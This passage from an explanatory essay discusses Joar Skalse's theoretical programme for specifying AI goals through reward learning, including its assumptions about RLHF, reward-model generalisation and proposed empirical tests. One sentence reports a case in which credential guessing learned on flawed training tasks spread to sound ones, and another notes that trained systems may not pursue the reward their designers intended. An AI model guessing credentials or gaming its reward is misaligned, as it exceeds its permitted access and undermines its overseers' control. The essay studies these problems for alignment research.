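Skalse argued for this kind of theory in 2025, as he was finishing his doctorate at Oxford. He argued that testing alone cannot give enough assurance about very powerful AI systems, and he wanted quantitative guarantees based on assumptions that others can inspect. He thought that with more researchers, the field could develop, within one to three years, a mathematical theory of how to specify goals for AI.

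Some people had asked him why he worked on reinforcement learning when language models seemed to have overtaken it. He answered that imitation can take a system only a little beyond what people already know how to do. A chess program that learns from human games might play slightly better than any one person by combining their best moves, but to invent new strategies it needs something like a reward to maximise. He therefore expects that people will eventually have to give a powerful system a reward function and let it optimise in an open-ended setting. His theorems apply to that problem regardless of which algorithm solves it.

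Reinforcement learning grew in 2026, and companies now train models to maximise rewards in many tasks, which supports part of this argument. But many of those rewards come from tests and AI graders, while Skalse's strongest results concern rewards inferred from human behaviour.

One reader doubted that the programme tackles the problem of specifying what people want, and thought it might instead help practical attempts to do so by clarifying which reward functions people can realistically specify. Skalse replied that if reward learning can solve the problem in practice, he expects the theory to show how and prove that the method works, and if it can't, to explain why. Another reader agreed with him that experiments show only how a system behaves in the tested environments.

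Skalse acknowledges that nearly all his results assume a single agent that can see everything relevant about its situation, that most describe what happens with unlimited data, and that they treat a person's preferences as fixed. He has studied RLHF much less than learning from demonstrations. For the simplest version of RLHF, in an environment without chance, he expects that the learned reward would still rank policies correctly if engineers were wrong about how noisy people's choices are, but not if they made any other error about how people choose. He also accepts that the theory does not address whether a trained system will pursue the reward its designers gave it, which may be the bigger problem.

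Whether such results apply to a large network depends on the kind of result. An impossibility theorem about labels, such as the one behind the Pell Grant example, holds for a learner of any size if it has only the labels to learn from. But a reward model also has knowledge from earlier training. Meta built its reward models from its chat models so that they would share the same knowledge, and such a network may well have been trained on text about how much the grant matters to poor families. It could in principle use that knowledge to rank the answers correctly. However, the usual loss doesn't reward doing so, because it penalises any prediction that departs from the 80% of labels against mentioning the grant.

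Guarantees are harder to apply to deployed systems because they typically require a network that can fit any reward and training that reaches the optimum. Nobody has shown that either is true of a chatbot. The worst-case theorems about misspecified choice models describe bad reward functions that a network trained in the usual way might never find.

In the exact solution for KL-penalised training, the best policy for one prompt depends only on the rewards for answers to that prompt, so changing the reward for one computer task should not affect behaviour on another. If Anthropic is right that credential guessing spread from flawed tasks to sound ones, the network was generalising in a way that this solution cannot describe. Such generalisation could also help, since a network might extend good behaviour to tasks with poor rewards.

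Some of the theory's predictions have held in tests on real networks. When Siththaranjan and colleagues mixed helpful and harmless labels, a model with 7 billion parameters showed the wider spread of scores they had expected. Companies could run a similar test on production data by fitting reward models with and without a record of who gave each label and under which instructions, then training a policy on each. If the two policies behaved alike, hidden context would matter less than expected from the theorems. Outsiders can't run this test because they don't have the labels.
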